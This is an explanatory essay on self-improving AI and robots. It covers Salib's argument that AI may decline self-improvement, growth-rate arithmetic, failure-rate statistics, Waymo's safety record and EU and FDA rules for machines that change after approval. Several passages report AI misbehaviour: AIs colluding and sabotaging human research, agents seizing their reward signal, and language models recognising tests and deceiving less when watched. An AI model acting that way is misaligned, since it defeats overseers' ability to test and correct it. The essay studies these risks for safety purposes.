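An AI that considers building a more capable successor faces the same problem as its human makers, because it can't be sure what the successor will do. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that it might therefore decide not to build one.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that a capable AI would put off improving itself if it understood the danger. A more capable successor with different goals would threaten it, just as a superintelligence might threaten humans, so the AI would wait until it could make sure that the successor shared its goals. Salib starts from the same assumptions as the usual view, which is that a capable AI would try to improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. When Salib writes that an AI "fears" or "wants" something, he means only that it acts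 as if it did.

An AI could train its successor with the same scoring system that trained the AI, but the successor might still end up with different goals. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Salib then imagines an AI that makes paper clips and has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same scoring system, but the successor finds that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting instead, which would be a dangerous failure for the first AI.

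Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: noticing this danger, improving itself, and giving a successor the right goals. He thinks noticing the danger is the easiest and giving a successor the right goals is the hardest. If he is right, and if AIs get to decide, AI progress should level off for a time at about human ability. Progress hasn't slowed since he wrote, but that doesn't refute him because people still decide whether to build the next model.

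Salib's argument is weaker for improvements that are unlikely to affect an AI's goals. A robot could fit a better gripper or save a useful routine with little risk of changing its goals. Salib accepts that improving hardware is relatively low-risk. He adds that it might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory, which people would have a better chance of noticing. But he also says that a much faster AI might still develop new goals.

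The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that has no view of its own interests. The coding agents that improve robots today work on another system because people tell them to, and Salib explicitly excludes such tools. Competition might also push AIs to improve themselves against their better judgement. Salib replies that AIs might cooperate more easily than people, for example by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human research to prevent more capable rivals, which would slow AI progress but would itself be worrying.

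Salib shows that the standard assumptions about goal-seeking machines aren't enough to determine whether such a machine would improve itself. He doesn't prove that capable AIs would refrain from doing so.

### Small differences in feedback

If a system does keep improving itself, its speed depends on the returns to improvement. A simple equation shows how much a small difference in those returns can matter:

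dA/dt = Aᵖ

A is the system's ability, and dA/dt is how fast that ability grows. The number p sets how strongly present ability speeds up further growth. When p is 1, ability grows by the same percentage in each unit of time, like money at a fixed rate of interest. When p is below 1 the percentage falls as ability increases, and when p is above 1 it rises. If A starts at 1, the solution when p is not 1 is

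A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p))

When p is 1, the solution is A(t) = eᵗ. The table shows ability for three similar values of p.

| Time | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 6.19 | 7.39 | 9.31 |
| 4 | 28.9 | 54.6 | 165 |
| 8 | 357 | 2,981 | 9.8 million |

At time 1, each value is only about 5% higher than the one to its left. At time 8, the highest value is about 27,000 times the lowest. With p = 1.1, ability becomes infinite at time 10. No real system can do that, so the equation must stop applying before then.

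To tell the three cases apart at time 1, an observer would have to measure ability to within 2 or 3%. Current measurements are much less precise. For example, METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. By time 4, the difference is obvious, but much less time is left to act on it. With p = 1.1, ability grows 165-fold in the first four units of time and about 59,000-fold in the next four.

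Small differences can grow in much simpler systems too. Heninger (2023) analyses a pinball that bounces off a round pin. Two balls on almost the same path leave the pin at slightly different angles, and further bounces off other pins widen the gap. People can predict that the driver will reach the airport because she corrects her mistakes as she goes. A feedback loop with p above 1 instead amplifies small differences, because an early lead makes the next gain come sooner.

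### Current estimates of the returns

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) measures the returns with r, the number of times output doubles when the total effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of output takes less time than the last.

This measure is closely related to p. If I is all the effort so far, ability is A = Iʳ. Suppose the system puts a fixed share of its output back into research, so that I grows in proportion to A. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(2 − 1/r), which means

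p = 2 − 1/r

When r is 1, p is also 1.

Past improvements in software give very different values of r. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best way to allocate resources), about 1.4 for training image-recognition models, and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. For AI software as a whole, they cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Another study, which accounts for the limited computing power available for experiments, gives a range of 0.5 to 2.

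Even the narrower range corresponds to values of p from 0 to 1.5, far wider than the range in the table. With p = 0, ability reaches only 9 by time 8, while with p = 1.5 it becomes infinite at time 2. So the available evidence fits both slow growth and a very rapid explosion.

For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start with a historical value of about 5 for r. They reduce it to 3 because research labour is only part of the input, then double it because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models. They lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already happened, and lower it again because chips are approaching physical limits. This leaves r "comfortably above 1", but every step involves a judgement.

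When several feedback loops run together, Davidson and colleagues add up their values of r. They estimate about a 75% chance that progress accelerates with the software and chip technology loops together, and about 90% with automated chip production added. In March 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson thought the software loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one.

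The history of the human population shows that acceleration can last a long time and then stop. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion in 2000. A larger population produced more food and more ideas, which supported an even larger population. But 80,000 Hours notes that population growth eventually stopped keeping pace with economic growth, and that economic growth has been steady for the past century.

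None of these estimates comes from robots that learn by practice. The usual way of counting effort may not suit such robots either, because it treats 200 people working for a year as twice the effort of 100. In the Push-T task, eight ENPIRE robots needed 16 hours of robot time in total to achieve what one robot had achieved in five.

### Limits from physical law

People who can't forecast how a technology will develop may still be able to work out how far it could go. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics would allow someone to write all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin. In 2007 scientists in Israel printed the entire Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Feynman was right about what was possible, but no one could have predicted from his argument that it would take 48 years.

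The engineer Eric Drexler later called this kind of work exploratory engineering. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, gives other examples. Scientists worked out what spaceflight would require before anyone had launched a spacecraft, and Alan Turing described what computers could and couldn't do several years before engineers built them.

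Reasoning from physical limits suits self-improving machines because the limits apply however much a machine changes. No software update can get more energy out of a battery than the battery holds. Forethought used this method to calculate how many robots sunlight could power, but the calculation doesn't predict whether anyone will build them.

The article extends the idea from physical devices to mathematical models of AI. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of idealised agents that maximise a reward signal would take control of the signal itself and stop pursuing the task it was meant to reward. In 2012 Bill Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid this under certain conditions. One condition is that its goal refers to its own model of the world instead of a reward signal.

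Some experts doubt that advanced AI will resemble these models, so the results are not forecasts. But the results revealed a real problem early, and ENPIRE locked its evaluator to guard against it.

A claim about what a machine cannot do is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. Chemists can be confident that no machine, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. But an engineer who looked only at the circuit diagram would have wrongly concluded that Bird and Layzell's circuit couldn't receive radio signals. Basic laws, such as the conservation of energy, are therefore a safer basis for such claims than a list of what each part is for.

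Basic laws can also allow so much that they offer little protection. Suppose a humanoid robot's battery stores 2 kilowatt-hours. In principle, that is enough energy to lift 100 kilograms more than 7 kilometres, so this energy limit rules out almost nothing the robot could do in a kitchen. Turning on a gas tap takes about a joule, less than a millionth of the energy in the battery.

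## What tests, trends and expert forecasts can tell us

Physical laws rule out very little that a robot could do in a kitchen, so its makers have to test it. A test gives evidence about one version of the robot in the conditions they tried. Testing works well for common failures, which show up within a few dozen attempts, but rare accidents take far more attempts to detect than most people expect. A self-improving robot may change before those tests are finished.

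### What 50 successes in a row prove

Suppose a robot has the same chance p of failing on every attempt, and no attempt affects the next. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Unless n is very small, the solution is close to

p = 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this p the 95% upper bound. The true failure rate could be higher, but then the robot would have been unlikely to get through the test.

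ENPIRE's agents worked towards goals such as 50 successes in a row. A robot that achieves this could still have a failure rate as high as about 6% (3/50, the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a household robot that handled 20 glasses a day would break more than one a day on average if each failure broke a glass. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts would pass the 50-attempt test 61% of the time, so the test can't reliably tell a fairly good robot from an excellent one.

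The bound is also too optimistic if the robot's makers test many versions and keep whichever one passes. If 20 versions all fail 6% of the time, there is a 60% chance that at least one of them will succeed 50 times in a row. A self-improving system selects versions this way constantly. Testing the chosen version again on new attempts corrects the problem, but takes more time on the robot.

Safety-critical work needs much lower failure rates. Aircraft designers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. Designers rely instead on backup systems and on analysis of how each part can fail, which requires knowing what the parts are and how they interact.

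The results of even a very long test apply only to similar attempts. Fifty attempts with a dry glass on a clear table are poor evidence of how a robot will handle a wet glass in a full sink. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel of automotive and robotics specialists who made the same point about whole machines. A model can do well in testing and still fail when a sensor degrades, a user does something odd, or the real camera has a lower resolution than the simulated one.

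### How many miles would be enough

Driverless cars are the best-measured physical AI, because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads and companies must report their crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Their standard was the record of human drivers in the United States, who in 2013 had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

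| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The 275 million figure again comes from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars, and would need other methods, such as simulation and small pilot schemes. They also warned that as the cars improved, verifying each change in performance would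 take many millions of miles.

The arithmetic was correct, but fleets have grown. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271 million by the end of June. At roughly 50 million miles a quarter, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and driving 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

The longest estimates also assume that the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND, the carmaker Volvo and Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance technology, had used statistics that are inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposed a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. After n miles, exact methods for small counts give an upper bound on the death rate of 3/n if there were no deaths, 4.7/n if there was one and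 6.3/n if there were two. A fleet with two deaths in 578 million miles would therefore have shown that its death rate was below that of human drivers. If its cars really had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, it would have an 87% chance of two deaths or fewer over that distance.

A very safe fleet of driverless cars could prove its safety from data on deaths within a few years, but no fleet has done so yet. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long studied driverless car safety, told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need about a billion miles. The company agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

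### Waymo's record so far

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes in five American urban areas with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below follow from its figures up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
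| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

These counts include every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with a moving Waymo car, whoever was at fault. Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at junctions, where it had 15 and human drivers would have had about 404. The smallest percentage reduction was in front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169, presumably because careful driving can't do much to prevent being hit from behind.

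The 95% is less certain than the 82%, because it is based on only three crashes. If Waymo's true rate were twice as high, Waymo would still have had a 15% chance of three or fewer such crashes. But even six crashes would be far below 58, so a large improvement seems real.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies have had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police, so the researchers read the reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Of the 736 crashes they examined from all companies, 22% met that standard. By this measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

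Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. The institute could not do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for comparing the companies' safety claims.

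### Safer than whom?

The result of a comparison like this depends on which human drivers are included. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right group for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace average traffic, but a sober professional driver would be harder to beat.

A dispute in New York shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo cars have fewer injury crashes than the city's taxis and other hired cars, but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller (2026), who writes a newsletter on transport, says the claim is wrong. Waymo's three serious crashes in 271 million miles make the claim hard to believe, and the company says that no public data on taxi drivers would allow a proper comparison across different kinds of crash.

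The age of the cars is another possible explanation, since newer cars protect people better and can brake automatically. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo tested this together, using insurance claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the difference, although the study was not independent of Waymo.

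Other gaps in the comparison are harder to fill. Waymo raises the human injury figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, but that percentage is a national estimate and may not fit every city. The company adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. Its cities get hardly any snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for reliable statistics and has since had some of its worst problems.

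Looking at individual crashes is a useful check on the totals. In 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious recent crashes. The one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, which better driving software would not have prevented.

### When the software changes

Waymo's published crash figures pool 271 million miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo explains that dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each. Such pooling is common in research on car safety, but it means that nobody has measured the crash rate of the version now on the road nearly as precisely as the overall rate.

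A rough comparison suggests that newer versions of Waymo's software haven't been worse than earlier ones at avoiding airbag crashes. Understanding AI reported that Waymo had driven 96 million miles up to June 2025 with 34 such crashes, against 159 expected with human drivers. That is 79% fewer. Subtracting those figures from the latest totals leaves 46 crashes in the following year, against about 278 expected, which is 83% fewer. The company may have revised its methods in between, so the small improvement means little.

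Waymo's record is good evidence about how it develops software. Before each release, its staff test the new version against fixed criteria and write a structured argument, known as a safety case, that the car is safe enough to drive without a person. If that process has produced many safe versions, the next one will probably be safe too. This inference becomes weaker if the process changes, as it would in a recursive system. Each new version would come from an improver that hadn't produced the earlier ones, so the record would cover neither the new driving software nor the process that produced it.

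Frequent updates also limit what testing can show. If each version of a system runs for m attempts without a failure, those attempts alone can show only that its failure rate is below about 3/m. A fleet the size of Waymo's drives around 17 million miles a month. If it changed its software monthly and nobody died, the upper bound for each version would be about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

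Common accidents are easier to monitor. At its present rate, Waymo would have about 11 injury crashes in those 17 million miles, so its engineers would probably notice an update that doubled the number. They might not notice an update that doubled serious crashes, even after a year. The fleet would have four or five instead of two or three, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

A high mileage total can also hide a particular fault. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 220 million miles by the time one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026. Fox Business reports that regulators counted this as the first such incident and estimated that every recalled car had the defect. The cars had the defect before the flood, but they had encountered too few deep puddles on fast roads to reveal it.

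Crash statistics don't include cars that drive past a stopped school bus unless they hit something. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the school district in Austin documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo says it has had no citations for this since March 2026, and the regulator's inquiry may yet find that later updates solved the problem. But the company had declared the fault fixed in November 2025, so its tests must have missed something that children and bus drivers then encountered.

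Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 for entering closed construction zones, and again in November for driving in closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that California had barred the cars from freeways a few days before the November recall, and that Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. Another recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's hand signals until something briefly hid the officer from view.

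None of this contradicts the crash figures, because a driver can be much safer than average overall and still do a few things that no competent person would do. For a machine that keeps changing, a low crash total is reassuring about the situations it meets every day, but much less so about rarer ones.

Household robots have no such record, and it would be hard to build one by counting collisions. Alt and colleagues point out that safety for driverless cars mostly means avoiding contact, while a robot that cooks or cleans has to touch things all day. Someone would have to decide which contacts count as failures, in many more kinds of situations than a car encounters.

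### Machines that can tell a test from real use

People who test a machine also assume that it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised a laboratory emissions test. The software cut emissions during the test and let them rise afterwards, to as much as 40 times the legal limit for some pollutants. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but training might lead an AI system to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

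Language models can often recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. Apollo Research and OpenAI, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found evidence that models took fewer deceptive actions when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be under test. Good test results would overstate how well such a model behaves in real use.

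Alt and colleagues expect models that control robots to recognise tests too. Simulated kitchens look and feel simulated, so a capable model could learn to associate them with tests. This remains conjecture, as they offer no data from robots. The little evidence available gives no sign that models behave better in simulators. In the study by Sun, Leet and colleagues, models that commanded the position of a robot's grippers refused harmful requests about as rarely with a simulated robot as with a real arm, though the study wasn't designed to look for this effect.

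If a robot recognised when it was in a simulator and acted more cautiously there, this would be hard to detect, because robots already behave differently in simulators for ordinary reasons such as friction and lighting. Researchers could build the same scene on a real table and in a simulator, then compare the robot's skill and caution separately. If it dropped more objects on the real table, ordinary differences between the simulator and reality would explain it. If it was just as skilful on the real table but stopped checking for people, the researchers would have a reason to worry.

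Testing on real robots would avoid the problem, but it is slow and expensive. It also can't be done ethically in some of the situations that matter most, such as when a toddler is in front of a robot holding a knife. Self-improvement may add another difficulty. If a robot's acceptance tests always take place in the same simulator, any change that makes it more careful there and less careful elsewhere will pass. This can happen even if the robot doesn't understand that it is being tested, because the tests select changes only by how the robot behaves in the simulator.

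### What more training data buys

Some companies think they can predict how good robots will become by measuring how their performance improves with more data. For years, language models' errors fell along a smooth curve as developers added text and computing power. In November 2025 Generalist AI, an American robotics company, claimed to have found a similar curve for robots. It had trained a model called GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled in homes, warehouses and workplaces, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week.

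The company measured how well its models predicted the next movement in recordings they hadn't seen. The error L fell with the amount of training data D according to a power law:

L = (c/D)^α

where c and α are numbers fitted to the results. Small models stopped improving after a while, but models with about 7 billion adjustable numbers or more kept going. If the curve holds, the company can calculate how much data it needs for a given error. The returns diminish, though. To halve the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, so with an α of 0.25, for example, it takes 16 times as much. These are a company's claims about its own model and its own recordings.

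*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots' performance in new places with new objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of different places and objects in the training data. The study collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 attempts on real robots. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same place hardly helped. Policies for two tasks, trained on data that four people collected in an afternoon, succeeded about 90% of the time in new places.

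That result is more encouraging for robots in general than for robots that improve by practising. A robot practising in one kitchen collects thousands of attempts in a single place, the kind of data that stopped helping. A fleet spread over a thousand kitchens would learn more from the same number of attempts.

A model's prediction error can fall without the robot getting better at its task, because the error is averaged over the whole recording. Suppose a recording lasts 30 seconds and the gripper closes in a third of a second. A model could predict the rest of the movement perfectly but close the gripper slightly too late, and it would have a very low average error while dropping the object every time. The error is also measured on recordings in which a person keeps the arm on course, so it leaves out the drift that can build up when the model controls the arm.

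New tasks are harder still. Alt and colleagues note that models trained on large and varied collections of robot data fail on unfamiliar tasks in benchmarks designed to test this, and perform worse when objects, instructions or surroundings are new. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 does better and can work in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. This is partly because of its unusual mixture of training data, 97.6% of which came from other sources, including different robots, web images and hand-written labels for parts of tasks. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that varied data helps than that more data does.

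Extrapolating a trend like this also assumes that developers will keep using much the same method. If a coding agent finds a better way to train the robot, the curve will shift by an amount that can't be predicted from the old data. A forecast based on that data could as easily be too low as too high, and small differences in feedback would make the error grow.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

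When there is no trend to extend, people ask experts. Expert forecasts about driverless cars have a poor record. In 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. According to IIHS, Google's project, which became Waymo, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

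Both men were selling something, so their optimism is unsurprising. Researchers with less at stake have also been wrong, but not always by being too optimistic. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave even odds that AI would write high-school essays by 2026, drive a truck by 2027 and work as a surgeon by 2053. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, years ahead of the forecast. The dates for truck driving and surgery have not yet arrived.

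There are too few cases to conclude that experts generally expect advances in software too late and advances in robotics too early. The forecasts for driverless cars and school essays fit that pattern, which is also consistent with the slow testing and worn parts that hold robots back. But the forecasters in 2012 had no coding agents or large pretrained models to consider, and someone who generalized only from driverless cars would have been too pessimistic about school essays.

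The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the choice of expert. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked some when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

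A single date from such a survey is of little use to a government planning for automated factories. The 69-year gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and that the wording changed what they considered. Questions about occupations may have made them think of physical work, regulation or customers who prefer a person, while questions about tasks made them think only of ability.

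Narrower forecasts are easier to check, as long as the forecaster says what would make them true. "Robots will do housework by 2035" could mean a robot that cleans one laboratory kitchen, a product that rich households can buy, or a machine in most homes. For driverless cars, similar stages came many years apart. Waymo began as a research project in 2009 and first carried members of the public without a driver 11 years later. Six years after that, its published crash record still covered only five urban areas.

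## Approving and limiting machines that change after approval

Product law is mostly written for machines that stay the same. A manufacturer shows that a design is safe, then sells copies of it. A self-improving machine may match the approved design on the day of sale and move quite differently a year later. If regulators required a new approval for every change, a robot that changed weekly would always be waiting for one. European and American law both let manufacturers avoid this by describing the permitted changes in advance.

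Suppose a care robot moves patients between bed and chair with one arm behind the shoulders and the other under the knees. After months of practice, it learns to tilt the patient forward and lift under the armpits instead. The new lift takes 40 seconds instead of 60 and rarely fails, but it puts much of the patient's weight on their shoulder joints. Whether anyone has to approve this lift depends on which law applies.

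### Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027 and has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Its definitions don't include that term, so it is unclear whether the requirements cover a robot that never learns on its own but receives a retrained policy from its maker every week.

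Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, including any foreseeable hazards from the way it is meant to evolve. The manufacturer defines the machine's task and the space it may move in, and the control system must keep it within both. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The machine must also keep versions of its safety software for five years and data on its safety-related decisions for one year.

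Who checks all this depends on what the learning software does. If it performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm, an independent assessor called a notified body has to examine that part. If it only moves the arm, and fixed devices protect people, the manufacturer can usually certify the robot without one. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep safety functions out of the part that learns. But then no outsider has to examine the care robot's lifting policy, even though a bad lift can injure a patient while every safety device is working.

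A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but the definition is narrow. It covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that affect the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The underarm lift meets the first two conditions, because nobody planned it and it endangers a patient's shoulders. It might not meet the last, since the obvious remedy is to correct the software, and that requires no new guard. The lift could still be illegal, because the machine must not change its own rules in a hazardous way, and the manufacturer must correct a product that no longer complies. But on a literal reading, nobody would have to approve the lift before the robot used it on a patient. The person or company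 that carried out the modification must arrange a new assessment, and it is unclear who that is when a robot has modified itself.

The regulation doesn't cover machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories, so it would probably not apply to many of today's self-improving robots. It also leaves out military machines and many household appliances.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

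The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a new assessment after a broader range of changes. The company that supplies a high-risk system can list planned changes to the system and its performance in the technical documentation, along with the methods that will keep it compliant. If the system keeps learning after sale, the listed changes don't count as substantial modifications. Any other change does count if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose, and the system then needs a new assessment even if it doesn't need a new guard.

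This rule no longer applies directly to most machines. In 2025 Perlo and colleagues argued that the AI Act and the machinery rules overlapped in confusing ways, and that existing robot regulations were ill-suited to machines that learn continuously. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which came into force on 27 July 2026, deals with the overlap by leaving AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

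The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission has to carry over, including those on risk management, human oversight, quality management and monitoring after sale. The list doesn't include Article 43, which contains the rule on changes determined in advance, though the listed documentation and quality-management requirements may carry over some of that rule. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a commentary from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, cautions that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes. It adds that harmonised standards for AI in machinery aren't available yet.

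The care robot would remain under the AI Act if its maker sold it as a medical device of a class that needs outside assessment, because the Omnibus did not change the Act's coverage of medical devices. The Act's high-risk rules for such products will apply from 2 August 2028. The body that assesses the robot as a medical device would also check the AI requirements. If the documentation allowed changes to the speed and height of the arms, the robot could make those changes without a new assessment, but the underarm lift would almost certainly need one.

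### The FDA's change plans

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI software, published in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes and states whether the software makes them automatically and whether every device gets the same ones. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will gather data and how it will retrain, test and release each new version. An impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

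FDA staff review the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change to the plan itself generally needs one too.

A plan for the care robot might allow new speeds and arm paths for the shoulder-and-knee lift. Each version would first have to complete 2,000 lifts of a weighted dummy, then 200 supervised lifts of patients, without putting more pressure on the skin. The underarm lift isn't in the plan, so the maker would have to go back to the FDA.

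| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker declares | Task, movement space, safety limits, foreseeable hazards of learning | Planned changes and the means of staying compliant | Specific changes, test methods and likely effects |
| Who checks | A notified body if the learning part performs a safety function, otherwise usually the maker | For a medical device, the body that assesses the device | FDA staff |
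| What triggers a new approval | An unplanned, riskier change that needs new protective measures | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | A significant change outside the plan |
| The underarm lift | Possibly no new approval | New assessment | New submission |

The FDA's approach fits self-improvement best, because someone outside the company reviews the method of change as well as the machine. But it works only for improvements that the maker can describe beforehand. A reviewer could hardly assess a plan to "find better ways of lifting", which would cover the underarm lift. The reviewer could assess a plan limited to speed and arm paths, but that would exclude the kind of discovery that makes a learning robot valuable.

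Recursive self-improvement would be even harder to fit into the plan, which covers one approved method of retraining and testing, because a recursive system changes that method too. Each change to the method could therefore take the robot outside its plan, even if the robot's next lift looked ordinary.

### Limits that learning cannot change

A speed filter would suit the care robot. It would run in a separate controller that the robot can't reprogram, and the same controller could keep the robot's arms in the area between the bed and the chair. Both limits can be set without predicting how capable the robot will become.

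Force is harder to limit on a robot that lifts people. Holding up a patient who weighs 100 kilograms takes about 980 newtons, so a cap on total force must be at least that high. This force puts about 4,900 pascals of pressure on the skin when it is spread over a fifth of a square metre of back and thighs, but 200 times as much when it is concentrated on 10 square centimetres. A cap on the pressure at each point of contact would protect the patient better, but the robot would need pressure sensors wherever it touches people.

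A fixed limit can also prevent the right action. A patient who slips is falling at about 2 metres per second after a fifth of a second, and a robot limited to 0.25 metres per second can't catch her. The automotive and robotics panel described by Li and colleagues said that driverless cars may need to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard, and it wanted a published order of priorities in place of rigid rules. This would suit a car, but every exception for the care robot requires its controller to recognise an emergency, such as a fall, so the controller can no longer be simple.

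Stopping raises the same problem. The Machinery Regulation requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping and that the machine not drop anything it holds. To stop safely, a robot carrying a patient must therefore hold her steady or lower her gently, which takes power and working software.

The underarm lift could injure a shoulder even if it met all these limits by being slow, staying between bed and chair, and putting little pressure on the skin.

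### Caps on the size and number of updates

Another approach limits the changes themselves. Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, propose that a robot should choose the combination of software and hardware changes with the best expected performance, minus the cost of making them, under three constraints:

R(next version) ≤ ε

C(software change) + C(hardware change) ≤ β

next hardware ∈ the set of safe configurations

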